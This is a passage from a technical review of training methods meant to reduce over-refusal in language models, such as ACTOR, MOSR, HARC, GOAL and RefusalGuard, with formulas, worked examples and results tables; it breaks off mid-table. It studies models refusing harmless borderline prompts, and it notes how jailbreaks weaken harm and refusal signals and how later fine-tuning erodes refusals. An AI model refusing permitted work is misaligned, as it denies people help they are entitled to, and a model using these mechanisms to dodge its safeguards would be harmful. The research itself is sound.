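$$\beta = \frac{d - R \cdot a}{\|R\|^2}$$

If the refusal direction $R$ is $(4, 0)$, the threshold is 10 and a borderline prompt $a$ is at $(3, 7)$, then $R \cdot a = 12$ and $\beta = (10 - 12)/16 = -0.125$. The shift is $-0.125 \times (4, 0) = (-0.5, 0)$, which moves the prompt to $(2.5, 7)$, on the boundary. A prompt at $(4, 7)$ has $R \cdot a = 16$ and needs a shift of $(-1.5, 0)$.

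The two prompts have projections $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$, so they need to lose one sixth and three eighths of their projections, respectively. ACTOR uses the same fraction for both. With a fraction of one quarter, the first prompt would move further than necessary and the second would still be refused. Dabas and colleagues argue that the right fraction is small and roughly constant for prompts near the boundary. It is small there, but it varies. With a threshold of 10, for example, a prompt at 10.2 needs to lose about twice the fraction that a prompt at 10.1 does. The correlation they found between projection and required shift is better support for scaling the shift with the projection.

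The fraction used is tiny, at 0.0015 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training program recalculates each target from the current hidden state before every update, so these small shifts can add up. The total shift therefore depends on the number of updates as well as on $\alpha$. Larger values of $\alpha$ quickly made the model less safe.

The training data included 100 borderline prompts, 210 ordinary ones and a set of harmful ones, without any responses. Compliance in the table is the average over five sets of borderline prompts, and safe responses are on AdvBench:

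| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Safe responses before | Safe responses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 61.5% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 60.5% | 84.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 71.8% | 77.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The paper's figure of 47.47% for the first gain is relative to the starting rate; the increase is 29 percentage points. The gains on the Llama models are large for a method that trains one layer in about four minutes, but on Gemma, compliance rose by only 5 points and safe responses fell by 1.5. AdvBench consists of openly harmful instructions, so it doesn't show whether ACTOR makes a model easier to trick with disguised ones.

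ACTOR needs very little borderline data. With only 25 borderline prompts, all from XSTest, Llama-2-7B-Chat still averaged 89.7% compliance over the five sets. Ordinary SFT reached 81.3%, and Surgical, the best of the steering methods tested, reached 86.4%. Computing Surgical's vector from OKTest instead of OR-Bench lowered its average compliance to 63.9%. These results come from repairing models that already over-refuse, so they don't show whether the same loss would prevent spillover while a model learns a new refusal.

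### Reducing the weight of some harmful prompts

A different approach is to train less on the harmful prompts most likely to cause spillover. Zhang and colleagues, whose classifiers mistook borderline prompts for harmful ones, do this with a method called MOSR. It starts from the erase and retain losses of circuit breakers. It then computes $\bar{h}$, the average hidden state of 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench, and gives each harmful example $x_i$ in a batch the weight

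$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\cos(h(x_i), \bar{h})/T}}{\sum_j e^{-\cos(h(x_j), \bar{h})/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much the weights differ. For two harmful examples with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the borderline average, the weights are 0.35 and 0.65 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.1$, the first example has almost no weight.

MOSR also changes the refusals in the retain data by putting a short piece of a harmful response before each one. This gives the model more evidence of harm before the refusal begins, and is meant to weaken its tendency to refuse at the first token based on the prompt alone. The best length was ten tokens. With 30 tokens, attack success against Mistral-7B on one test rose from 11.3% to 46.7%, because the model often failed to switch back to refusing.

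Zhang and colleagues also ran circuit breakers and X-Boundary. Attack success here is the average over a range of mostly single-turn jailbreaks, and refusal is the average over PHTest, OR-Bench's hard subset and FalseReject:

| Model and method | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | | |
| None | 13.7% | 40.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.5% | 45.2% |
| X-Boundary | 11.3% | 41.8% |
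| MOSR | 8.6% | 25.4% |
| **Mistral-7B-Instruct** | | |
| None | 46.1% | 13.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 9.3% | 37.5% |
| X-Boundary | 11.0% | 27.4% |
| MOSR | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | | |
| None | 18.1% | 15.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.9% | 15.6% |
| X-Boundary | 17.1% | 15.0% |
| MOSR | 17.1% | 14.8% |

On Llama, MOSR improved both measures over the original model, which is rare. On Mistral, each drop in refusal came with slightly more successful attacks, so part of the difference between methods is how cautious they make the model. X-Boundary again refused fewer harmless prompts than circuit breakers, but it also stopped fewer attacks, so this rerun is weaker evidence for it than the original comparison, where attack success was equal.

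No method had much effect on Qwen. But in the original X-Boundary experiments, circuit breakers cut the success rate of one attack on a Qwen2.5-7B chat model from 76.0% to 15.5%. The training by Zhang and colleagues, which lasted at most 180 steps, was probably too weak on this model to compare the methods.

The stated reason for why the weighting works is also doubtful. The weights in a batch already add up to 1, but the printed loss divides by the batch size again. With batches of four, this would cut the erase loss to about a quarter of its unweighted strength, and weaker safety training would itself reduce spillover. But weaker training can't explain why Llama refused fewer harmless prompts than it did originally.

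Raising the temperature $T$ from 2 to 4 changes the weights in the two-example case only slightly, from 0.43 and 0.57 to 0.46 and 0.54. Yet Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard subset rose from 54.6% to 70.4%. Such a large change suggests that other differences between the runs mattered too. Giving the harmful examples random weights with the same spread would test whether similarity to borderline prompts matters.

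### Repetitive refusals and the Variance Concentration Loss

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, attribute spillover to similar responses rather than to similar prompts, the explanation behind the methods so far. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases whatever the prompt, so a model may learn these phrases too well and produce them too readily.

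Responses in three large safety datasets were repetitive. Only 4.8%, 10.3% and 15.2% of their adjacent word pairs were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. *Entropy*, which is low when a few words make up most of the text, was also lower in all three.

To connect this to refusals, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data and tested it on XSTest. Their false-refusal figure rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the mixture, and to 97% when it made up all of it. They define this figure as the precision of rejecting benign prompts, which would normally mean the share of a model's refusals that fall on benign prompts, so it may not be a refusal rate. Under that definition, a model that refuses 10 benign and 10 harmful prompts would score 50%, the same as one that refuses 100 of each.

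Neither reading fits the numbers well. If the figure is precision, a model that refused every XSTest prompt would score only 56%, because 250 of the 450 prompts are harmless. To score 97%, a model trained only on safety data would have to answer nearly all the harmful prompts while refusing harmless ones. If the figure is an ordinary refusal rate, a model trained without safety data refused 63% of harmless prompts, which is also surprising. Later in the paper, the researchers use the heading "False Refusal" for a score where higher is better. If the first experiment used that score, its trend would mean the opposite of what they conclude.

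Even on the intended reading, the experiment changes the number of refusals, not their wording. A direct test would compare varied wording with repetitive wording while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. The best related evidence is still the control by Chen and colleagues, in which pairing ordinary prompts with refusals concentrated the training gradients in fewer directions. This shows that refusals affect gradients, but not that their repetitiveness makes the model refuse harmless prompts.

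The proposed remedy is the *Variance Concentration Loss* (VCL), which the researchers add to ordinary SFT. It takes hidden states from layers about 30% to 50% of the way through the model and finds the directions in which they vary most. If $\sigma_j$ is the strength of direction $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VCL}} = -\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}$$

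The fraction is the share of variation in the top $k$ directions, and the minus sign makes training increase it. With $k = 1$, squared strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give a loss of −0.8, while 4, 3 and 3 give −0.4, which is worse. The formula therefore rewards concentration, which matches the text around it. But the abstract describes the loss as penalising concentration and attributes false refusals to concentrated variance. Either the formula has the wrong sign or the abstract's explanation of false refusals is wrong.

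VCL raised Llama-3.2-1B's scores (higher is better) from 0.51 to 0.86 on XSTest, from 0.53 to 0.76 on OKTest and from 0.76 to 0.87 on OR-Bench, while safety scores also rose. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved by similar amounts. These gains are large for a loss that uses no class labels and treats every prompt alike. But the paper's explanation contradicts its formula, so the results need an independent rerun before anyone relies on them.

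### Tying refusal to harmfulness

HARC changes how refusal relates to the model's detection of harm. It uses a harmfulness direction, measured at the last token of the user's request, and a refusal direction, measured at the token just before the response. Chua and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks weaken one or both. For example, some disguised prompts still register as harmful but no longer trigger refusal. They also found that a model often detects harmful content while writing it, when it is already committed to answering.

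HARC trains both signals to appear together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between a prompt's hidden states and the two directions. For harmful and harmless prompts, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$$

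With a margin of 0.5, a harmful prompt at $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$ has a loss of 0.4, all from the missing refusal signal. Equivalent losses apply to the first 32 tokens of the response. Another term trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, and a final term keeps its output probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original ones. The harm and refusal signals have separate terms, so the formula doesn't make either depend on the other. Any link between them has to come from training, which raises both on the same prompts.

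The layers are also unusual. HARC acts on layers 25 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32, where the harmfulness and refusal directions differ most, whereas DCR and ACTOR work near the middle of the model. The table gives average attack success over four jailbreaks and refusal rates on harmless prompts:

| Model and method | Attack success | XSTest | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
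| SFT on the same data | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| None | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| SFT on the same data | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| HARC with DPO | 26.0% | 5.7% | 9.4% |

HARC cut attack success by more than three quarters on both models and lowered refusal on XSTest. Refusal on CoCoNot fell on Qwen and rose by less than a point on Llama, too little to matter. SFT on the same prompts caused heavy spillover, so HARC's training method made a large difference. However, HARC has a term that keeps the model's outputs on harmless prompts close to the original model's, and the SFT baseline did not. That term could account for much of the gap, so SFT with the same term would be a fairer comparison.

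The harmless training prompts were ordinary conversations, and HARC was tested on fairly easy borderline prompts. Both models already answered most of these. A tougher test would use OR-Bench's hard subset, where models are more likely to mistake harmless prompts for harmful ones. Strengthening the link between perceived harm and refusal should make a model refuse such prompts more firmly, unless training also corrects the mistake.

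HARC's weakest result also suggests that it depends on how strongly the model represents a prompt as harmful. On Llama, HARC reduced the success rate of jailbreaks that hide a request in computer code only from 35% to 29%, because the model barely represents those prompts as harmful. X-Boundary's separate loss and DCR address the earlier step of distinguishing harmful prompts from borderline ones, so either could complement HARC.

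## Must weight updates be constrained as well?

A hidden-state loss changes how a model represents prompts, but ordinary refusal training still updates the weights to fit its own examples. Chen and colleagues argue that a contrastive loss could offset these updates only if it had a large coefficient, which might harm the model's safety or usefulness. Their method, GOAL (Gradient Orthogonalization with contrAstive Learning), therefore also modifies the weight updates.

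### How GOAL works

The training data consists of 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers and 100 borderline prompts with answers. GPT-4o wrote all the responses. Training then works like this:

1. Before training starts, the program computes the gradient of the SFT loss on each harmful prompt. This gives 200 vectors, with one entry for every trainable weight.
2. Singular value decomposition finds the top ten directions of these vectors, which span the refusal subspace. The program doesn't change them afterwards.
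3. At each training step, the program computes a separate gradient for every example. It removes the part of each borderline prompt's gradient that lies in the refusal subspace, and leaves the gradients of harmful and ordinary prompts whole.
4. It computes a Circle loss on the last-layer hidden states of harmful and borderline prompts, and adds 0.1 times the gradient of this loss to the average from step 3.
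5. It updates LoRA weights in a block of middle layers (12 to 22 in Llama-2-7B-Chat).

If the columns of $V$ are the ten directions, the matrix $P = VV^\top$ picks out the part of a vector inside the subspace. Step 3 replaces a borderline gradient $g$ with

$$\tilde{g} = g - Pg$$

Each batch has only four examples, too few for many comparisons, so the program stores the 64 latest hidden states from each class and compares new ones with those. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat took 9.55 minutes, compared with 9.53 for ordinary SFT, and finding the subspace took about two more minutes. Compliance changed by less than two points on every test set when other sets of harmful prompts were used to find the subspace.

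The last layer is a reasonable place for the contrastive loss, because the classes are hard to tell apart there. In the researchers' appendix, a linear classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random borderline one about 86% of the time at layer 13 and 68% at layer 29, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the coupling in layers 12 to 22 depends on the inputs to those layers, which a loss at the last layer controls only indirectly.

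### The projection in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two weights and the refusal subspace is the first axis. The average harmful gradient is $(4, 0)$. For one borderline prompt, the gradient for the helpful answer is $g_{\text{help}} = (1, 2)$, and the gradient for a refusal is $g_{\text{ref}} = (3, -1)$. GOAL changes the helpful gradient to $(0, 2)$.

A step along any of these gradients changes the log-probability of a response by the learning rate times an inner product. The table leaves out the learning rate. The last column is the change in the refusal preference margin, the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the answer:

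| Gradient used for the step | Helpful answer | Refusal | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, (4, 0) | +4 | +12 | +8 |
| Borderline, original, (1, 2) | +5 | +1 | −4 |
| Borderline, projected, (0, 2) | +4 | −2 | −6 |

The two steps together raise the margin by 4 with the original borderline gradient and by 2 with the projected one. The projection helps here, but the harmful step still moves the borderline prompt towards refusal by 8.

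### What Proposition 2 guarantees

Chen and colleagues' Proposition 2 has two parts. Let $\bar{g}$ be the average harmful gradient and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on the helpful answer to a borderline prompt. Then

$$\tilde{g} \cdot P\bar{g} = 0, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta - \eta\tilde{g}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\eta\,\|(I-P)g\|^2 + \mathcal{O}(\eta^2)$$

Both parts are correct and follow almost directly from the definition of a projection. According to the second part, the model still learns the helpful answer unless the whole gradient lies in the refusal subspace. But it learns more slowly. In the example, the answer's log-probability rises by 4 instead of 5.

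The first part concerns the reverse of spillover, which is how training on a borderline prompt affects refusal of harmful ones. The inner product of the borderline update with a harmful gradient measures this effect, so removing the overlap protects wanted refusals. Spillover comes from the harmful update acting on the borderline prompt. GOAL changes neither that update nor the borderline prompt's sensitivity to it, so the first row of the table is the same with or without the projection.

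Projection didn't consistently make models safer, though it should have if this protection were its main benefit. Compared with ordinary SFT, projection without the contrastive loss raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 97.7% to 98.4% on Gemma-7B-it and from 97.9% to 98.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but lowered it from 99.8% to 98.8% on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Average compliance on borderline prompts rose on all three models, which the proposition doesn't explain.

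AdamW scales each parameter's step separately, which could also put back some of what the projection removes. Chen and colleagues found that only 3.6% to 4.7% of the rescaled gradient's length lay in the refusal subspace, about 86% less than without projection. This is a minor problem compared with the untouched harmful updates.

### When projection lowers the preference for refusal

A separate result in Appendix L of the paper compares the projected step with the original one. To first order, projection gives the lower refusal margin if

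$$Pg_{\text{ref}} \cdot Pg_{\text{help}} > \|Pg_{\text{help}}\|^2$$

With a single refusal direction, this condition means that the two gradients point the same way along it and the refusal gradient has the larger component. In the example, the condition holds because $3 \times 1 > 1^2$. Training on the helpful answer also promotes the refusal through their shared direction, and projection removes that side effect.

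If the helpful gradient is $(-1, 2)$ instead, the original step lowers the margin by 10, but the projected step lowers it by only 6. Here, training on the answer directly reduces refusal, and the projection removes that effect.

Between 69.5% and 76.1% of held-out borderline prompts met the condition, depending on the model and the stage of training. The median ratio of the left side to the right was 1.12 to 1.21, so the typical advantage was small. Chen and colleagues call the condition sufficient but not necessary, but to first order it is also necessary, because their formula gives a higher margin whenever the inequality is reversed. For roughly a quarter of the prompts, projection should therefore make refusal more likely than the original step would.

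The condition also describes how a prompt's own update affects that prompt. The held-out prompts contributed no updates, so any benefit to them came from updates on other prompts.

Projection lowered the average margin on held-out borderline prompts by only 0.025 to 0.055 more than ordinary SFT, which lowered it by 0.24 to 0.31.

Results for PCGrad, an older method for training on several objectives, fit this analysis. PCGrad removes the overlap between two gradients only when they point in opposing directions, which includes cases like the second example, where removal hurts. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, average compliance was 85.2% with PCGrad, 85.5% with ordinary SFT, and 87.4% with GOAL's projection. PCGrad also edits the harmful and ordinary gradients, so these results support the analysis only indirectly.

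### Constraining the harmful updates instead

Chen and colleagues left the harmful gradients unmodified because the model needs them to learn refusal. Two other methods constrain the safety updates to preserve general ability. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes the main directions of general-task gradients from each safety update. The method in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts the change to a weight matrix so that its output on hidden states from general data stays the same.

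A similar constraint could target spillover directly. In the first example, the borderline prompt's margin depends on the difference between the refusal and helpful gradients, $(2, -3)$. Removing this direction from the harmful gradient turns $(4, 0)$ into about $(2.8, 1.8)$, so the harmful step no longer changes that margin, but the model learns to refuse harmful prompts about 31% more slowly. Protecting many borderline prompts would remove many directions and might leave too little of the update to teach refusal.

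### Results and ablation

The table gives average compliance over five sets of borderline prompts and the share of safe responses to 516 harmful prompts. Some training prompts came from XSTest, PHTest and OR-Bench's hard subset, and the researchers removed these from the test sets. None came from OKTest or CoCoNot. GPT-5.1 judged the responses. G-7B is Gemma-7B-it, and L-7B and L-13B are the two Llama-2 chat models.

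| Method | Compliance, G-7B | Compliance, L-7B | Compliance, L-13B | Safe, G-7B | Safe, L-7B | Safe, L-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 61.9% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 76.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| SCANS | 69.6% | 82.2% | 77.8% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Surgical | 77.5% | 84.0% | 79.0% | 94.0% | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| DCR | 77.4% | 86.3% | 81.4% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 97.9% |
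| ACTOR | 79.9% | 88.4% | 83.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| GOAL, projection only | 82.8% | 87.4% | 86.8% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| GOAL, contrast only | 80.6% | 86.3% | 85.1% | 97.9% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| GOAL | 85.7% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 99.8% |

GOAL had the highest average compliance on every model and was at least as safe as ordinary SFT. Over five repeated runs, its compliance was higher than that of ACTOR, its strongest competitor, by a statistically significant margin in 13 of 15 comparisons.

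Adding projection to the contrastive loss raised average compliance by 4.5 to 5.1 points. This is good evidence that constraining weight updates helps, but it doesn't show that constraints are necessary, since ACTOR beat projection alone on Llama-2-7B-Chat without constraining updates. On that model, moving GOAL to early or late layers reduced compliance more than removing either component did.

The gains also appear in human ratings. Three master's students rated Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to 200 borderline prompts without knowing which method had produced them. They marked 21.5% of responses as refusals after ordinary SFT, 15.0% after ACTOR and 10.0% after GOAL. The share of responses that answered the question and scored at least four out of five for both helpfulness and correctness was 66.5%, 70.0% and 76.0%, respectively. About 14% of GOAL's responses therefore weren't refusals but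 still fell short of that standard.

### How the earlier methods did in reruns

These experiments also test the earlier methods independently. DCR complied more often than ordinary SFT in only 7 of the 15 comparisons, 4 of them on Gemma. ACTOR did so in 10, Surgical in 6 and SCANS in 5. DCR also gave fewer safe responses than SFT on both safety tests with all three models. It lowered MMLU accuracy from 46.8% to 44.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 53.7% to 51.4% on the 13B model, while SFT changed it by less than half a percentage point.

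A good defense of DCR is that Lu and colleagues designed it for base models, to separate the classes before the model learns to refuse. Chen and colleagues applied it to chat models that already refused many borderline prompts. Separating hidden states at that point may limit further spillover, but it doesn't directly teach the model to answer prompts it already refuses.

The training data favoured SFT too. SFT trained on 100 borderline prompts with helpful answers, whereas DCR's contrastive stage used 250 without them. The researchers say they left DCR's other settings unchanged, which would mean its second stage had no answered borderline prompts either.

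However, DCR trained on some of the XSTest test prompts, which gave it an advantage. Its 250 training prompts came from OR-Bench's hard subset, XSTest and PHTest in a ratio of 2:1:1, with about 62 from XSTest. The test set contained 225 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, so at least 37 of those 62 must have been in it. DCR still complied less often than SFT on XSTest with two of the three models.

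A test on base models would be stronger evidence. In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare DCR with ordinary refusal training on the three base models that Lu and colleagues used, and DCR does better in all 15 comparisons. But these figures probably don't come from a new run, because on both Qwen models, DCR's scores for XSTest, safety and MMLU, and its average on the other four sets, match the originally published scores to the percentage point.

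As a baseline, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary instructions in the refusal-training data with OR-Bench prompts, keeping the total at 21,000 examples. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on OR-Bench rose from 34% to 76%, above the 71% achieved with DCR. The comparison favors the baseline, which was trained on prompts from the same collection as the test, and the researchers don't report the retrained model's safety score. Even so, the result weakens the case that borderline prompts need a contrastive loss to be useful.

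### Whether a refusal boundary lasts

Developers often fine-tune a model again after safety training, which can undo the refusals it learned. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to prevent this by keeping later training out of refusal-related directions. They freeze the original weights and train small modules that edit hidden states. If an edit changes $h$ to $\tilde{h}$, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ picks out the part of a vector in the original model's refusal directions, the training loss includes the penalty

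$$\lambda\,\|P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{h} - h)\|^2$$

averaged over the edited tokens. Suppose that refusal depends only on the first entry. An edit of $(1, 0.2)$ then costs $\lambda$, while an edit of $(0.2, 1)$ costs only $0.04\lambda$. GOAL removes refusal directions from some weight updates completely, whereas RefusalGuard only discourages changes along them, and does so in the hidden states.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with harmful AdvBench requests after further training, along with its accuracy on the new task. GSM8K contains maths problems, MedQA medical questions and OpenOrca general instructions:

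| Further training data | Harmful compliance, LoRA | Harmful compliance, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 70.5% | 0.9% | | |
| GSM8K | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

After LoRA training on maths problems alone, the model answered more than a third of the harmful requests. RefusalGuard prevented most of this damage but lowered accuracy on the new task by about two points.

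LoRA and RefusalGuard differ in more than the penalty, so a better control is RefusalGuard with the penalty switched off. Attacks succeeded 41% of the time without the penalty, 12% at a strength of 0.1 and 7% at 0.5, the last matching the rate before fine-tuning. The penalty itself therefore accounts for much of RefusalGuard's resistance to attacks. The score on useful tasks fell from 78.1% without the penalty to 77.2% at 0.1 and 74.9% at 0.5.

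This is strong evidence that refusals of harmful prompts can survive later training, but Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report no results on borderline prompts, so their tests would miss a rise in over-refusal. A penalty that holds the original refusal directions in place might also preserve the original model's mistakes. The published tests of DCR and GOAL end with refusal training, so they don't show whether either method's gains would survive further fine-tuning.

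### Older and smaller models

All these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. GOAL's main results come from Llama 2 (2023) and the first Gemma (2024). RefusalGuard's come from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families (all 2024).

Qwen3-8B, from 2025, is the newest model Chen and colleagues tested, and it had much less over-refusal to correct. Before any extra training, it answered 84% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset and at least 93% in the other four sets. GOAL complied more often than SFT on all five, but only by 0.2 to 2.3 points. DCR tied with SFT on one set and did worse on the other four, and it lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.4 points compared with the original model.

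No test of GOAL, DCR or RefusalGuard on a 2026 model has turned up. Measurements of current models suggest that three of GOAL's five test sets would now be too easy. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a group of recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, consistently refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts and at most 1.7% of those in OKTest and CoCoNot. The models still differed on OR-Bench's hard subset, with refusal rates from 6.2% to 32.8%.

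Opus 5 refused 6.2% of that subset, and a separate input classifier blocked another 17.4% of the prompts. Changing the model's hidden states or weights could reduce only the model's own refusals.

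## Can refusal be confined to one harm category or task?

DCR, GOAL and most of the other losses described so far treat harmful prompts as a single class, and several of them pull those prompts' hidden states together. That suits the lookalike version of the problem, but a developer who wants a model to refuse legal questions and keep answering health questions needs to separate prompts within that class. Work on this category version has mostly edited weights directly or steered hidden states while the model runs, and these methods can serve as baselines for hidden-state losses.

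### Editing the weights for one category

C-ΔΘ, the method of Kasliwal and colleagues, changes only the parts of a model that contribute most to refusal. For a category such as crime, it works like this:

1. The program runs the model on each harmful prompt twice, once followed by a refusing opening ("I have to decline") and once by an agreeable one ("Sure! Allow me to").
2. For every output channel of the MLP steps, it estimates how far the next-token prediction would move if the channel took its value from the agreeable run instead of the refusing one. It makes the estimate from gradients, using a technique called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.
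3. It keeps the 15% or 20% of channels with the largest average effect. These form the category's *circuit*, and the weights that feed them are less than 5% of the model.
4. It trains two copies of the model on about 700 harmful prompts from the category, changing only the circuit's weights. One copy learns the refusing openings and the other learns the agreeable ones.
5. It subtracts the complying copy's weights from the refusing copy's and adds a multiple of the difference to the original model.

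If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$ are the refusing and complying copies, the edited model is

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the original model, 1.2 in the refusing copy and 0.9 in the complying one. The difference between the copies is 0.3, so a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5 raises the original weight by 0.15, to 1.15. Changes shared by both copies, such as adaptation to the style of the prompts, cancel out. The result is an ordinary model that needs no extra computation when it runs.

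These steps don't show the model the boundary between categories such as crime and health, because training uses only prompts from the target category. The researchers also collect a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt, but their formula for finding the circuit compares a refusing and a complying opening to the response after the same harmful prompt. It therefore ranks channels by how much they contribute to refusing rather than complying, and those contributions may be much the same for every category.

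### Comparison with steering

The simplest alternative is *global steering*, which adds one refusal direction to the hidden states for every prompt. Kasliwal and colleagues computed that direction from harmless instructions followed by the opening words of either a refusal or an agreeable reply, so it contains no information about any category.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a gated version, CAST. While the model reads the prompt, CAST computes the cosine similarity between a hidden state in an early layer and a *condition vector*. It adds the refusal direction in later layers only if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold. A developer can combine several conditions, or flip the comparison so that the model refuses everything except one category, which would suit a single-purpose chatbot. CAST can use the same refusal direction for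 every category because the gate determines which prompts the direction affects.

The experiments tested six Llama and Gemma models on each of five harm categories, for a total of 30 settings. Each category had 500 harmful test prompts, and all five shared one set of 500 ordinary harmless instructions. The table gives averages over the six models for three of the categories. "Unmasked editing" makes the same kind of weight change as C-ΔΘ in the MLP output layers, but without selecting a circuit.

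| Method | Crime refused | Harmless refused | Health refused | Harmless refused | Legal refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 0.9% | 12.0% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Global steering | 81.4% | 43.4% | 71.5% | 43.4% | 59.7% | 43.4% |
| CAST | 70.5% | 15.5% | 53.3% | 6.8% | 41.2% | 11.8% |
| Unmasked editing | 81.6% | 9.4% | 44.3% | 9.1% | 37.6% | 9.1% |
| C-ΔΘ | 82.7% | 5.1% | 41.4% | 7.3% | 39.1% | 10.4% |

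C-ΔΘ raised refusal of the target category in all 30 settings. After editing, that refusal rate ranged from 14.2% for health to 92.8% for hate, both on Gemma-3-12B-IT. Refusal of harmless prompts ranged from 0.6% to 15.8%, although the paper's text gives 12.8% as the maximum.

C-ΔΘ is clearly the most selective method on crime, refusing about as many crime prompts as global steering and unmasked editing but far fewer harmless ones. This advantage mostly disappears on health and legal prompts. CAST refused more health prompts than C-ΔΘ on average, and slightly fewer harmless ones. On Gemma-3-12B-IT, CAST refused 47.4% of legal prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones, compared with 36.2% and 11.8% for C-ΔΘ. The paper's claim that C-ΔΘ beats CAST on both measures therefore doesn't hold in every case.

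CAST was erratic, however. With the crime gate, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused 48.6% of harmless prompts, the same as with global steering, which suggests that the gate was open for nearly every prompt. In *AlphaSteer* (2025), models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of maths problems, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the gate classified most of these problems as harmful. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text and found that the gate instead often stayed shut, especially on the small Gemma 2 model, so stronger steering made little difference.

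The thresholds may explain some of this. Kasliwal and colleagues set them at cosines between 0.035 and 0.051, where the hidden state is nearly perpendicular to the condition vector, so a slight change in the hidden state can open or close the gate. They also chose each gate for how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts, as did *PatchBench* (2026). A gate meant to open for crime and stay shut for health would have to be tuned on prompts about both.

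### How much the circuit matters

To test whether the circuit matters, Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edit at the same strength with the *lowest*-ranked channels. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusal of the target category was 20 points lower on average than with the real circuit. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, the lowest-ranked channels did almost as well as the real circuit for two categories. Refusal was 87.0% versus 91.0% on hate and 70.6% versus 74.2% on sexual content, with no more refusals of harmless prompts in either case.

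Even the Llama result is not decisive. The edit to the lowest-ranked channels made the model refuse at most 1.8% of harmless prompts, so a stronger version might have matched the other edit on the target category while still refusing few harmless prompts. Comparing the two edits at the same refusal rate would settle this.

The results also come from single runs and seem sensitive to tuning. In the main comparison, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the crime edit refused 67.0% of crime prompts and 10.8% of harmless ones. In a later table, the same model with a crime edit did much better on both measures, refusing 81.2% of crime prompts and 1.4% of harmless ones. Differences of a few points between methods are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

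### A spillover matrix

Ordinary harmless instructions can't show whether an edit for crime also makes a model refuse health questions. Kasliwal and colleagues provide some evidence on this in a table meant for another purpose. They ran every edited model on *SORRY-Bench*, a test that *SORRY-Bench* (2024) describes as 440 unsafe instructions spread evenly over 44 topics, and grouped the topics to match their categories. The results for Gemma-3-4B-IT can be read as a matrix, in which each column is an edit and each row is a kind of prompt:

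| Prompts | Number | Before | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 180 | 63.9% | **92.8%** | 85.0% | 93.9% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
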